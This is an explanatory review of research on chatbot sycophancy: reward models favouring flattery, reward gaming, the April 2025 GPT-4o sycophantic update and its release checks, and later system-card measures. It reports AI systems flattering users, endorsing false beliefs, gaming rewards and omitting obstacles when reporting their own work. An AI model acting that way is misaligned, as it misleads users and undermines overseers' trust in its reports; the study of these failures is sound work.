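The closest later test confirmed that a chatbot can learn to target users, but only under certain conditions. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when some users want validation and the chatbot is not told which ones. Its setup came from *RLVER* (2025), a method for training empathetic chatbots with simulated users. Each simulated user reports an emotion score from 0 to 100, and the final score is the reward. *RLVER* used this score partly to avoid the reward hacking that affects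 learned reward models. Of the 500 simulated users, 24.6% privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong.

Zhang and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, with different shares of these validation-seekers. They tested each version on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault. A reply counted as an endorsement if it told the poster that they were not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs, regardless of its tone.

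Before training, the model endorsed about 34% of the posters who were at fault and 61% of those who were not. Training with no validation-seekers among the simulated users left the rate for posters at fault almost unchanged. Each additional ten percentage points of validation-seekers raised that rate by about 3 points as measured by one judge model and 4 as measured by another. The rate for posters who were not at fault also rose.

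The model had become more willing to endorse posters, but no worse at recognising fault. The researchers separated these two possibilities using signal-detection theory, which here treats the model as scoring each poster for how blameless they seem and endorsing everyone above a bar. The original percentages fit two bell curves whose centres are about 0.69 standard deviations apart, with the bar 0.41 above the centre for posters at fault. According to one of the judge models, raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50% lowered the bar by about 0.46. If the curves stayed where they were, the model would then tell 52% of the posters at fault and 77% of the others that they did nothing wrong, so the gap between the two groups would still be large.

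Asking for honesty gave users little protection. When posters at fault asked to be told if they were wrong, training still raised the rate at which the chatbot endorsed them by about 11 percentage points, compared with 13 without the request. The validation-seekers' preferences therefore also affected the answers given to users who had asked for honesty.

The results changed when the researchers stated each user's goal in words during training. The chatbot then endorsed at least 96% of posters who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault. Among the other posters, it endorsed fewer of those at fault than the original model had. Williams and colleagues found the same targeting. The calculation above suggests that the results changed because the chatbot could now please each group separately, instead of having to settle on one way of treating everybody.

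The two studies had different results on how clear a cue must be for a chatbot to learn which users to target. Favourite colours were enough for Williams and colleagues' chatbot, but in the one run where Zhang and colleagues marked the type of user with a meaningless tag, the chatbot did not learn to target anyone. The reward in that run also developed differently than in the others, so the result is inconclusive.

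Zhang and colleagues also found that common tests do not detect the change. On standard sycophancy tests, their trained Qwen models scored within about 4 points of the original, and a measure of emotional validation did not rise. Yet the rate at which the same models endorsed posters who were at fault rose by 6 to 25 points. A chatbot can therefore become more willing to take a user's side without sounding warmer.

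These results also come from simulated users, and mostly from one family of models. The researchers therefore tested empathetic chatbots that other teams had trained and released. Five of the six usable chatbots were more likely than the models they were built from to endorse posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty. Kardia-R1's rate was 64%, compared with 30% for its original model. The released chatbots differ from their original models in training data and method as well as in reward, so the mix of users may not be the cause. The researchers had predicted the effect in advance for two of the chatbots, and one of those did not clearly show it.

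## Preference models that score flattery and agreement highly

A more common way to train a chatbot on human judgement is to pay raters to choose the better of two replies to the same message. Developers use these choices to train a preference model, whose score is then the chatbot's reward. The preference model can learn to score compliments and agreement highly even if nobody asked the raters to favour either.

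### From choices to scores

A preference model reads a conversation and a reply and outputs a single number, the reply's score. Developers usually link scores to choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, named after a 1952 paper by two statisticians:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A)).

If A and B have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 point raises A's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula.

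The data record which reply a rater chose but not why, so choosing a reply because it is correct looks the same as choosing it because it is kind. The network therefore learns to score replies on whatever features help predict the choices. Suppose raters choose the warmer of two otherwise equal replies 56% of the time. The best-fitting scores then put the warmer reply ahead by log(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24 points.

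Reinforcement learning can turn this slight preference into a habit. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies the odds of the warmer reply by exp(0.24/β). If β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 11, so a chatbot that gave the warmer reply half the time before training would give it 92% of the time afterward. Each rater compared two replies to one message, so their choices don't measure how much warmth people want over many conversations.

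### What raters' choices favour

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) was the first detailed study of whether such choices encourage sycophancy. The researchers found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user doubted its answer.

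All five assistants had been trained partly on human feedback, so the researchers examined 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's published dataset of raters' choices. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, politeness, friendliness, optimism and agreement with the user's beliefs. A regression then gave each feature a weight, in effect applying the Bradley–Terry formula with the weighted sum of the features as the score. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices not used to fit it, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

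With everything else equal, a single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by at most about 6 percentage points, the same size as the warmth effect in the example above. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although an authoritative tone sometimes mattered more. Raters also favoured truthful replies. When a user is wrong, the preferences for truth and for agreement conflict, and which one prevails depends on their weights and on the rest of the reply. The result relies on GPT-4's labels for which reply is more truthful, but the researchers found a similar pattern with labels from Claude 2.

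### Mixed effects of optimisation

Sharma and colleagues then optimised replies against the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They measured biased feedback (kinder comments on an argument the user likes), biased answers (answers that shift with the user's stated belief) and mimicry (how often the assistant repeated a user's mistake about who had written a poem). Williams and colleagues later used tests similar to the first two.

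Best-of-n sampling with up to 32 replies reduced biased answers and mimicry. In two separate reinforcement learning runs, however, biased feedback, the measure closest to flattery, increased, and it was the only measure to rise in both. Mimicry also increased in the run that produced Claude 2. In the other run, which used a different preference model, biased answers increased and mimicry showed no clear trend.

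Both methods used scores from the same preference model, but mimicry fell with one and rose with the other. The effect of a preference model therefore also depends on the chatbot being trained, the training messages and the method. Some sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, as it was in the small open models that Yang and colleagues tested later.

To reduce sycophancy, the researchers also began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for an honest reply regardless of their own opinions or mistakes, and the assistant agreed. The same preference model then selected less sycophantic replies. It had evidently learned something about which replies were truthful, but did not fully apply this in ordinary conversations.

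In another test, users stated one of 266 misconceptions and asked for a comment. The preference model scored a persuasive reply endorsing the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Part of that result may reflect a preference for fuller replies. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the false reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the false reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

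Human raters also chose the truthful reply less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They did not necessarily hold these misconceptions themselves, so flattery can't fully explain their errors. They had no internet access, and many probably didn't know the answer. More ratings of the same kind would repeat such errors. Sharma and colleagues suggested combining the judgements of more raters or helping raters.

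### Noise, correlation and unfamiliar replies

Like the trained metrics that Deriu and colleagues tested, a preference model can score ordinary replies accurately and still reward bad ones. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) identified three causes in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*: annotation errors, natural correlations and a shift in the kind of text the model has to score. Their examples come from puzzles, translation and summaries, but all three causes could also produce excessive cheerfulness.

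In one experiment on annotation errors, a program was trained to complete Sudoku grids, because a computer can check every result. The reward came from a classifier trained on a million grids, including 500 invalid ones labelled as valid. Those 500 were the only training grids that ended in 7. The classifier was right on 99.3% of its test grids but accepted every one of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7. After reinforcement learning, about 85% of the program's grids ended in 7 and fewer than 15% were valid, although the average reward was above 0.8.

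A chatbot could learn a cheerful opening in the same way. Suppose a tired rater approves a batch of poor replies that all begin "What a wonderful question!" If few other replies in the data begin like that, a few hundred careless approvals could make the phrase a reliable source of reward.

Natural correlations can mislead a model even when every label is right. In a set of Chinese-to-English translations, experts marked 98.3% of ellipses as free of errors. When a translation program was trained on a reward learned from these labels, it began to put ellipses in more than three-quarters of its translations, and its score on a standard quality measure fell from 23.1 to 21.0 or less. Similarly, raters may mostly see cheerful replies in conversations about good news, where cheerfulness is appropriate. A preference model trained on their choices could then also score cheerful replies to bad news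 highly. Meta's chatbots learned to say "bye" too early from a similar correlation.

A shift occurs when the policy starts to write text unlike the text the reward model has learned to score. Pang and colleagues trained a summariser with a reward for being faithful to the source. The shortest summary in the reward model's data had seven tokens (words or parts of words), but after training, more than 90% of the summariser's outputs had two or fewer. Similarly, if a chatbot's raters never saw a reply with more than one compliment, the preference model's score for a reply with six is unreliable. If that score is too high, training will favour such replies.

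One repair is to keep the policy close to human text, for example with a KL penalty or a classifier meant to distinguish its output from human writing. However, one translation program became repetitive even under a fairly strong penalty. Another repair is to collect new ratings for the latest replies and retrain the reward model. New ratings should quickly expose cheerful answers to bad news or replies with six compliments, but they can't correct a bias that the raters share. For that case, Pang and colleagues suggested adding written principles.

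### Pairs that differ in one feature

Friendlier replies may also be longer or better organised, so a correlation in raters' choices doesn't show which feature earned the score. Bharadwaj and colleagues avoided this problem by using counterfactual pairs, which are answers that differ mainly in one feature. For flattery, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to agree more with the user, then rewrote the result to remove the agreeable language. They compared the two rewritten versions, so any general effect of rewriting was present in both.

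Researchers made pairs of responses that differed in length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness, and compared reward models' choices with the majority choice of three people. People chose the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, while the reward models chose it in 60.1%. For jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. The reward models chose the more sycophantic version about as often as people did, but disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of those pairs, compared with about 50% expected from random choices.

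That figure may be weak evidence about the reward models, because the human raters hardly agreed with each other. The reported agreement rate implies that all three raters agreed on only about 22% of the sycophancy pairs with a clear majority, while random choices would be unanimous 25% of the time. The raters may have been indifferent to mild flattery, in which case the majority choice on these pairs was largely chance.

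The researchers also tested a fix that added training data. They took pairs of replies in which neither had the unwanted feature, and had GPT-4o add it to the reply the rater had rejected. They then trained the reward models on these new pairs. The table shows the change in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Feature | How often the model chose the version with the feature | How often the model disagreed with people |
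|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| List formatting | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The repair clearly worked for vagueness and jargon, and the models' scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. For sycophancy, neither change is distinguishable from zero. The researchers used only 500 new sycophancy pairs, compared with 750 to 1,000 for each of the other features. They attributed the rise in disagreement to overcorrection, because the models had already chosen flattery slightly less often than people did. Using people's choices as the standard also has a weakness, because if people are indifferent to flattery, a reward model that learns to penalise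 it will appear less accurate.

### When optimisation increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the condition under which training on a preference model makes a chatbot agree more with false beliefs. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the reference model endorses it with probability p and corrects it otherwise. For the best policy under a KL penalty,

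new probability of agreeing = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × c),

where a is the average of exp(reward/β) over the reference model's agreeing replies and c is the same average over its corrections. Agreement therefore increases exactly when a is greater than c. If the penalty is strong, this comes down to whether agreeing replies have the higher average reward. As the penalty weakens, the highest-scoring replies count for more and more.

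The table gives two hypothetical cases in which the reference model agrees with the user 20% of the time. In the first, every agreeing reply scores 0.5 more than every correction. In the second, every correction scores 1, while a tenth of the agreeing replies score 2 and the rest score 0.

| Rewards | Before training | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement always scores slightly higher | 20% | 29% | 40% | 75% |
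| Agreement usually scores lower, but sometimes much higher | 20% | 13% | 18% | 79% |

In the second case, corrections earn an average reward of 1, while agreeing replies earn 0.2. Mild optimisation therefore makes the chatbot more truthful, but strong optimisation leads it to the few agreeing replies that score highest. A developer who tested the chatbot only after mild training would expect further training to help.

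Shapira and colleagues showed that if the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices, agreeing replies earn a higher average reward than corrections exactly when the raters' average log odds of choosing agreement over correction are positive. An agreeing reply can therefore win most comparisons and still earn a lower average reward. Suppose raters prefer it 60% of the time against nine out of ten corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log odds are 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595, or about −0.09, so corrections have the higher average reward.

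Raters may favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. The researchers therefore conjectured that the bias is stronger when users rate replies to their own messages, but they did not test this.

They tested how common the problem is by taking factual questions, adding a user's wrong suggestion or objection, and having a model write 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections for each. In roughly 30–40% of cases, publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score. Best-of-n sampling then increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest. This could help explain the mixed results from Claude 2's preference model, since a test that averages over both kinds of question may show a rise or a fall depending on the proportion of each.

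The formula also implies that training changes little when the reference model almost never agrees with the user's mistake. If p is 0.1% in the first case above, the new probability at β = 0.5 is still below 0.3%. But a model's confidence in its answer may not last once the user objects. Yao and colleagues found that when the objection named an alternative answer, most post-trained models abandoned high-confidence answers as often as low-confidence ones.

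As a correction, Shapira and colleagues proposed subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief:

λ = β × log(a / c) if a is greater than c, and 0 otherwise.

This brings the probability of agreement back to the reference model's level. In the first case above, λ is 0.5 at every β, which cancels the advantage of agreeing. In the second case, λ is zero at β = 1 and β = 0.5, where training already reduces agreement, and about 0.54 at β = 0.2. The researchers proved that the corrected policy is the closest in KL divergence to the uncorrected one among all policies that agree no more often than the reference model. The penalty therefore preserves as much as possible of what the chatbot learned from the reward.

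The correction can't make the chatbot less sycophantic than the reference model, so if the reference model endorses 20% of false beliefs, the chatbot could still endorse 20%. Calculating a separate λ for every message would take too much computation, so the researchers suggested a single penalty that prevents sycophancy from increasing on average, but they did not train a chatbot with it. A developer would also need a program that recognises agreement with false beliefs, and the policy could learn to exploit that program's mistakes, for instance by endorsing a belief indirectly.

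### Raters who value courtesy

Some of what these studies measure may be a reasonable preference for courtesy. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues note in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) that sycophancy research does not evaluate how people perceive the replies, and that sycophancy is hard to distinguish from related concepts. A rater who chooses the more courteous of two equally accurate replies has not made a mistake. If the user is upset, tone is part of the reply's quality, and a tactful correction may be more likely to convince than a blunt one.

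This objection applies more to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* than to the study of Claude 2's preference model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used GPT-4o to write the flattering versions, with instructions to make answers more agreeable without going over the top, so a rater who chose one may have liked ordinary tact. In the Claude 2 study, the replies that endorsed misconceptions were false. Courtesy can't justify preferring them, because a correction can be courteous too. A preference for courtesy in a single comparison also doesn't justify a policy that is warm in almost every reply.

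Counterfactual pairs could separate a preference for courtesy from a preference for agreement. In one set, the two replies would differ in courtesy but state the same facts. In another, they would have the same tone, but only one would endorse a false belief. In principle, a penalty on agreement with false beliefs already makes this distinction, because it doesn't reduce the reward for courteous corrections. In practice, the program that detects agreement would have to avoid counting "I can see why you'd think that" as agreement when it introduces a correction, as it often does.

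## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in late April 2025 and withdrew it within days. Its training combined several rewards, including a new one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI explained the failure in two posts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was short and appeared in the week of the rollback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and described how the company trains and tests its updates. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, criticised the first post as "relatively thin" but welcomed the second, comparing it to the reports engineers write after an outage.

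### From release to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, users' feedback and the company's monitoring had shown that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the effect quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

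OpenAI intended the update to make the model's default personality "feel more intuitive and effective". Instead, the company wrote, GPT-4o drifted towards replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The news article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

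Besides flattering users, the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, according to OpenAI. A reward for positive wording alone would probably not have produced replies that join in a user's anger, because such replies sound negative.

### How a new reward could weaken an old one

Between May 2024 and the rollback, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. For each one, it trained the model to imitate good replies and then used reinforcement learning with several reward signals. OpenAI says it considers, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, when it chooses these signals. The weights given to the signals affect the result as much as the signals themselves.

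The April update changed the use of feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user between conversations) and how recent the training data was. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It did not say what that signal measured. OpenAI also said that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

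A reward signal can lose influence without changing if another signal takes some of its weight. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank reply 0.3 points above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 0.5 points above the frank one. If training uses a weighted average of the two, the flattering reply scores higher when the thumbs signal has more than 37.5% of the weight.

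Several changes can also have a much larger effect together than any one has alone. In the next example, the frank reply starts with a lead of 0.30, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.12. The reference model gives each reply half the time, and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1. The last column follows from the formula for the best policy under this penalty.

| Changes included | Lead of the frank reply | Flattering replies after training |
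|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 5% |
| Any one | 0.18 | 14% |
| Any two | 0.06 | 35% |
| All three | −0.06 | 65% |

A developer who tested the three changes separately would see each one raise the share of flattering replies by about 9 points. Adding these increases would predict that about a third of replies would be flattering with all three changes, but the actual share would be nearly two-thirds. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published its own. They illustrate how changes that "had looked beneficial individually" could cause trouble in combination, as OpenAI's "early assessment" suggested.

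OpenAI described the thumbs ratings differently in the two posts. In the first, it presented them as a regular part of how it teaches its models, and said that this time it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the second, it said the update had added a reward based on them. Both can be true if earlier models had learned from the ratings in some other way, but OpenAI did not explain the difference.

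### The release checks

| Check | What it covered | Outcome for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Fixed sets of messages on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, and questions on subjects such as suicide and health | No failure reported |
| Expert testing | How the model felt to experienced staff | "Slightly off", according to some |
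| Live comparison | Ratings, side-by-side choices and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Sycophancy test | | Not part of the release process |

The offline tests looked good even on behaviour, but OpenAI later judged that they weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy. A model can be sycophantic only if it has something to agree with or praise. A test of bare maths questions would miss the problem however many questions it had, because the user never offers a wrong answer or shows any work.

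The safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered attempts to misuse the model. The user who asked for affirmations about hunger was playing someone at risk, not someone planning to harm others. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination (stating invented facts) and deception, but it used them mainly to track progress rather than to block a launch.

Expert testing came closest to detecting the model's sycophancy. OpenAI's staff call these sessions "vibe checks" and use them to catch what automated tests miss. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the testers explicitly reported it. Some were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style. They may have noticed that the model was warmer but not that it had also become more willing to endorse whatever users told it.

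OpenAI trusted its favourable figures over its testers' unease and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Willison thought the biggest mistake was giving the automated tests and the live comparison more weight than the testers' impressions. The figures were unlikely to reveal the problem, because none of the offline tests measured sycophancy and a sycophantic model was likely to do well in the live comparison. With figures that could have revealed it, the decision would have been easier to defend, since a few people's impressions are often wrong and a company that always deferred to them would reject many good updates.

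### Why counting approval could not reveal the problem

In a live comparison, or A/B test, a company gives some users the new version and others the old one, then compares how the two groups respond. If the company assigns users at random, a large enough test can show that the new version caused any extra approval, but not why users approved.

Suppose 100 people show a chatbot something they have written, and half of the pieces are good. Users give a thumbs-up to 80% of replies that praise their work and 40% of replies that criticise it. The old version praises the good pieces and criticises the poor ones, so its approval rate is 60%. A new version that praises everything gets 80%. All of the 20-point gain comes from the 50 people whose work was poor, and they are all now worse informed. A version that gave much better advice might also reach 80%, so developers could not tell the two apart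 by approval rate alone.

Testing on more users would make the 80% figure more precise but no easier to interpret. Side-by-side choices have the same weakness, because people may pick the reply that flatters them. The problem is worse when the training reward comes from the same feedback buttons, as it partly did here, because the comparison is then not independent of the reward.

A live test can detect sycophancy only if it includes a measure that gets worse when flattery increases. A company could have graders check a random sample of replies from each version for undeserved praise and unjustified agreement. It could also ask users for a second rating weeks later, once they know how the advice worked out. OpenAI acknowledged that its live tests had lacked the right signals.

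The same users' feedback nevertheless exposed the problem soon after the full release. One likely reason is that far more people were using the model. If one user in 10,000 complained, a test with 20,000 users would produce two complaints, which are easy to overlook, while 500 million users would produce 50,000. Written complaints also describe what went wrong, information that an average of thumbs-up ratings doesn't contain.

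### How far the evidence goes

The update was clearly more sycophantic than the version before it, since users complained and OpenAI agreed with them and withdrew it. OpenAI's account of the release decision is credible, because the company had little to gain from admitting that it released the update despite its testers' doubts.

The evidence that the thumbs reward was to blame is much weaker. It comes from OpenAI itself, a week after the event, and is hedged throughout. For instance, OpenAI said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a general effect. It published no measurements of how much the behaviour had changed. Outside analyses, such as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), which compares the company's statements with its actions, must rely on publicly reported information.

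Isolating the cause would take an experiment, such as training eight versions of the model, one for each combination of the three changes, and running the same sycophancy test on each. No one has published such an experiment on GPT-4o. Meta's trial of a reward for hearts did isolate the effect of the weight given to users' approval, but it used a different model and did not test for sycophancy.

### New release rules and GPT-5

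OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as grounds for stopping a launch, even if they are hard to quantify and the live comparison looks good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It added that it had not fully recognised how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and that such use would become a larger part of its safety work.

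Some promises in the first post would less clearly reduce sycophancy. OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose between several default personalities. Long-term satisfaction should reflect bad advice better than an immediate rating does, but people can stay satisfied with a chatbot that always takes their side. A choice of personalities could help users who dislike flattery, but users who enjoy it might choose a more flattering personality.

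OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-5, on 7 August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes the model's safety tests, includes figures for sycophancy. It reports that OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy in conversations resembling real ones and used the score as a reward signal in training. OpenAI then tested two versions of the model: gpt-5-main, which is faster and answers most questions, and gpt-5-thinking, which reasons at length before it replies.

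| Model | Score on fixed messages (lower is better) | Change from GPT-4o | Change in live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 | | |
| gpt-5-main | 0.052 | −64% | −69% (free users), −75% (paying users) |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.040 | −72% | |

The live figures come from random samples of replies in early A/B tests. These tests improved on those of April because OpenAI checked the replies for sycophancy instead of relying on whether users liked them. Sycophancy fell by a similar amount in the live tests and the fixed-message tests, so the fall probably wasn't limited to the fixed messages.

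The figures are still hard to interpret. OpenAI did not explain what a score of 0.145 means, and it gave only the relative fall in live use. A 69% reduction could mean that sycophantic replies fell from 10% of all replies to 3.1%, or from 1% to 0.31%. OpenAI also did not give separate results for flattery and for agreement with false beliefs. The baseline was the latest GPT-4o, not the version withdrawn in April, so the card does not show how unusual that version was.

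It is also unclear whether the test used the same scoring method as the training. If it did, part of the improvement may be over-optimisation, meaning the model learned to avoid only the forms of sycophancy that the method detects. An independent test would settle this, such as one where people judge whether each reply's praise and agreement were justified.

Many users disliked GPT-5's manner, and OpenAI had removed the older models from ChatGPT's menu when it released GPT-5. The data company Surge AI described a backlash from people who found GPT-4o more personable and engaging, and GPT-5 "stiff and robotic". OpenAI soon gave paying users access to GPT-4o again. In mid-August it said it was making GPT-5 warmer and friendlier. It also said that internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy, but gave no figures.

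These complaints show the commercial pressure on a developer that reduces sycophancy. If training also removes warmth, some users will think the model has got worse and rate the earlier one higher. The complaints aren't evidence that users wanted false agreement, since a reply can be both friendly and accurate.

OpenAI later retired GPT-4o. By October 2026, at least 13 lawsuits against the company alleged that the model had caused harm, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. The withdrawn update was in use for about five days, so the lawsuits probably concern GPT-4o more generally. The article also repeats OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds. The live figures for gpt-5-main support that claim, but its 64% reduction on fixed messages is slightly less than two-thirds.

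### What later safety reports measure

After GPT-5, OpenAI added tests of related problems. In its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (October 2025), OpenAI reported that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update to ChatGPT's default model, and that the update had reduced unsatisfactory replies in conversations about distress by 65–80%. Later system cards also cover emotional reliance, which includes replies that encourage people to depend on the chatbot instead of other people.

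OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the ChatGPT models released on 6 August 2026, has no section on sycophancy. The closest measures it reports come from long conversations with simulated users, designed to draw out bad replies. The table shows the share of replies that followed OpenAI's policies. GPT-5.5 Instant was the previous default model, and Luna is the smaller of the two new models.

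| Subject | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.991 | 0.981 | 0.977 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.989 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
| Self-harm | 0.967 | 0.901 | 0.911 |

The share of replies that broke the policy on emotional reliance rose from 1.1% to 3.9% with Sol. OpenAI considered Sol largely comparable to the earlier model on these tests and reported a statistically significant decline only for self-harm. The test conversations are deliberately difficult, so the rates do not apply to ordinary use.

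OpenAI also reported that live experiments had found no increase in undesirable replies on any of the three subjects. It released the models and said that it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. As in April 2025, OpenAI went ahead with a favourable live result despite a warning from elsewhere. This live test, however, looked for bad replies, which makes it better evidence than a count of approving users. It could still have missed a rare failure if the sample was small.

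None of these measures can replace a sycophancy test. A chatbot can encourage dependence or confirm a user's false belief without doing the other. The August results therefore can't show whether the improvement reported for GPT-5 has lasted.

The same difficulty applies to the next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Its sections on model safety, health and alignment give no separate score for sycophancy, but they do include tests of whether the model is honest about its own work. In coding tasks chosen to invite dishonesty, Sol misrepresented what it had done four times as often as Astra.

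*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review by the blogger thezvi of the system card for two later OpenAI models, quotes the company's finding that both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. These omissions may have causes other than sycophancy, but they can have the same effect as the false booking confirmations in Williams and colleagues' simulations.

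Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5.5 is even less specific. The *System Card* (2026), dated 22 September, describes results on a group of standard tests, including user wellbeing, as "broadly comparable" to those of Claude Opus 5. A stable wellbeing result does not show that flattery or false agreement stayed the same.

Some evidence of improvement comes from researchers independent of the developers. Digital Trends reports that researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce users' possible delusions or encourage unhealthy reliance on the chatbot. Reinforcing a delusion is a severe form of sycophantic agreement, so Transluce's finding suggests progress on the most dangerous cases. It does not show how often current models agree with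 ordinary mistakes or praise mediocre work.

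## Whether a warmer tone makes a chatbot more sycophantic

After users complained about GPT-5's manner, OpenAI made the model friendlier and said that sycophancy had not risen. Researchers can test whether warmth increases sycophancy by making a model warmer and checking whether it agrees with more mistakes. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) did this with five models in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. All five became less accurate, and accuracy fell more when users stated a false belief.

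### Training models to sound warm

The researchers sampled 1,617 conversations, containing 3,667 replies, from about 100,000 that ChatGPT users had donated. They balanced the sample across factual, technical, creative and other requests. GPT-4o rewrote each reply to sound warmer, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts unchanged. The researchers then trained Llama 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o itself to imitate the rewritten replies. The training used no reward, so it can't show reward hacking, but it does test whether a model that learns to be warm also learns to agree with users.

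The researchers measured warmth by comparing how probable a text is after words like "My friend said" and after words like "The stranger said". Warm texts are relatively more probable after the first. Warmth scores rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the researchers tested each model after two passes. Human raters also found the new replies warmer.

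The test consisted of 500 questions from each of three standard collections and 125 questions about conspiracy theories and disinformation. The models answered in free text, and GPT-4o marked the answers.

| Questions | Rise in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |

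Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.43 percentage points in a regression that allowed for differences between models and tasks. It multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by about 1.53, so a model that got 20% of questions wrong before the training would get about 28% wrong after it. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) describe the warm models in a press release as "up to 30% less accurate", and the paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 percentage points. Those larger figures presumably come from the worst-affected models and conditions.

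In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026), a user asks whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models answer that this is a hoax, but a warm model might begin, "Coughing is an interesting response when someone is experiencing a heart attack".

### Sad users and false beliefs

Ibrahim and colleagues then added a sentence to each question. Some sentences expressed an emotion, while others described the user's relationship to the chatbot or how much depended on the answer. In half the conditions, the user also suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

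| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Deference to the chatbot | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These figures come from several regressions, so small differences between rows mean little. Anger and happiness did not change the gap significantly, but sadness did, which matters because people who turn to a chatbot for comfort are often sad.

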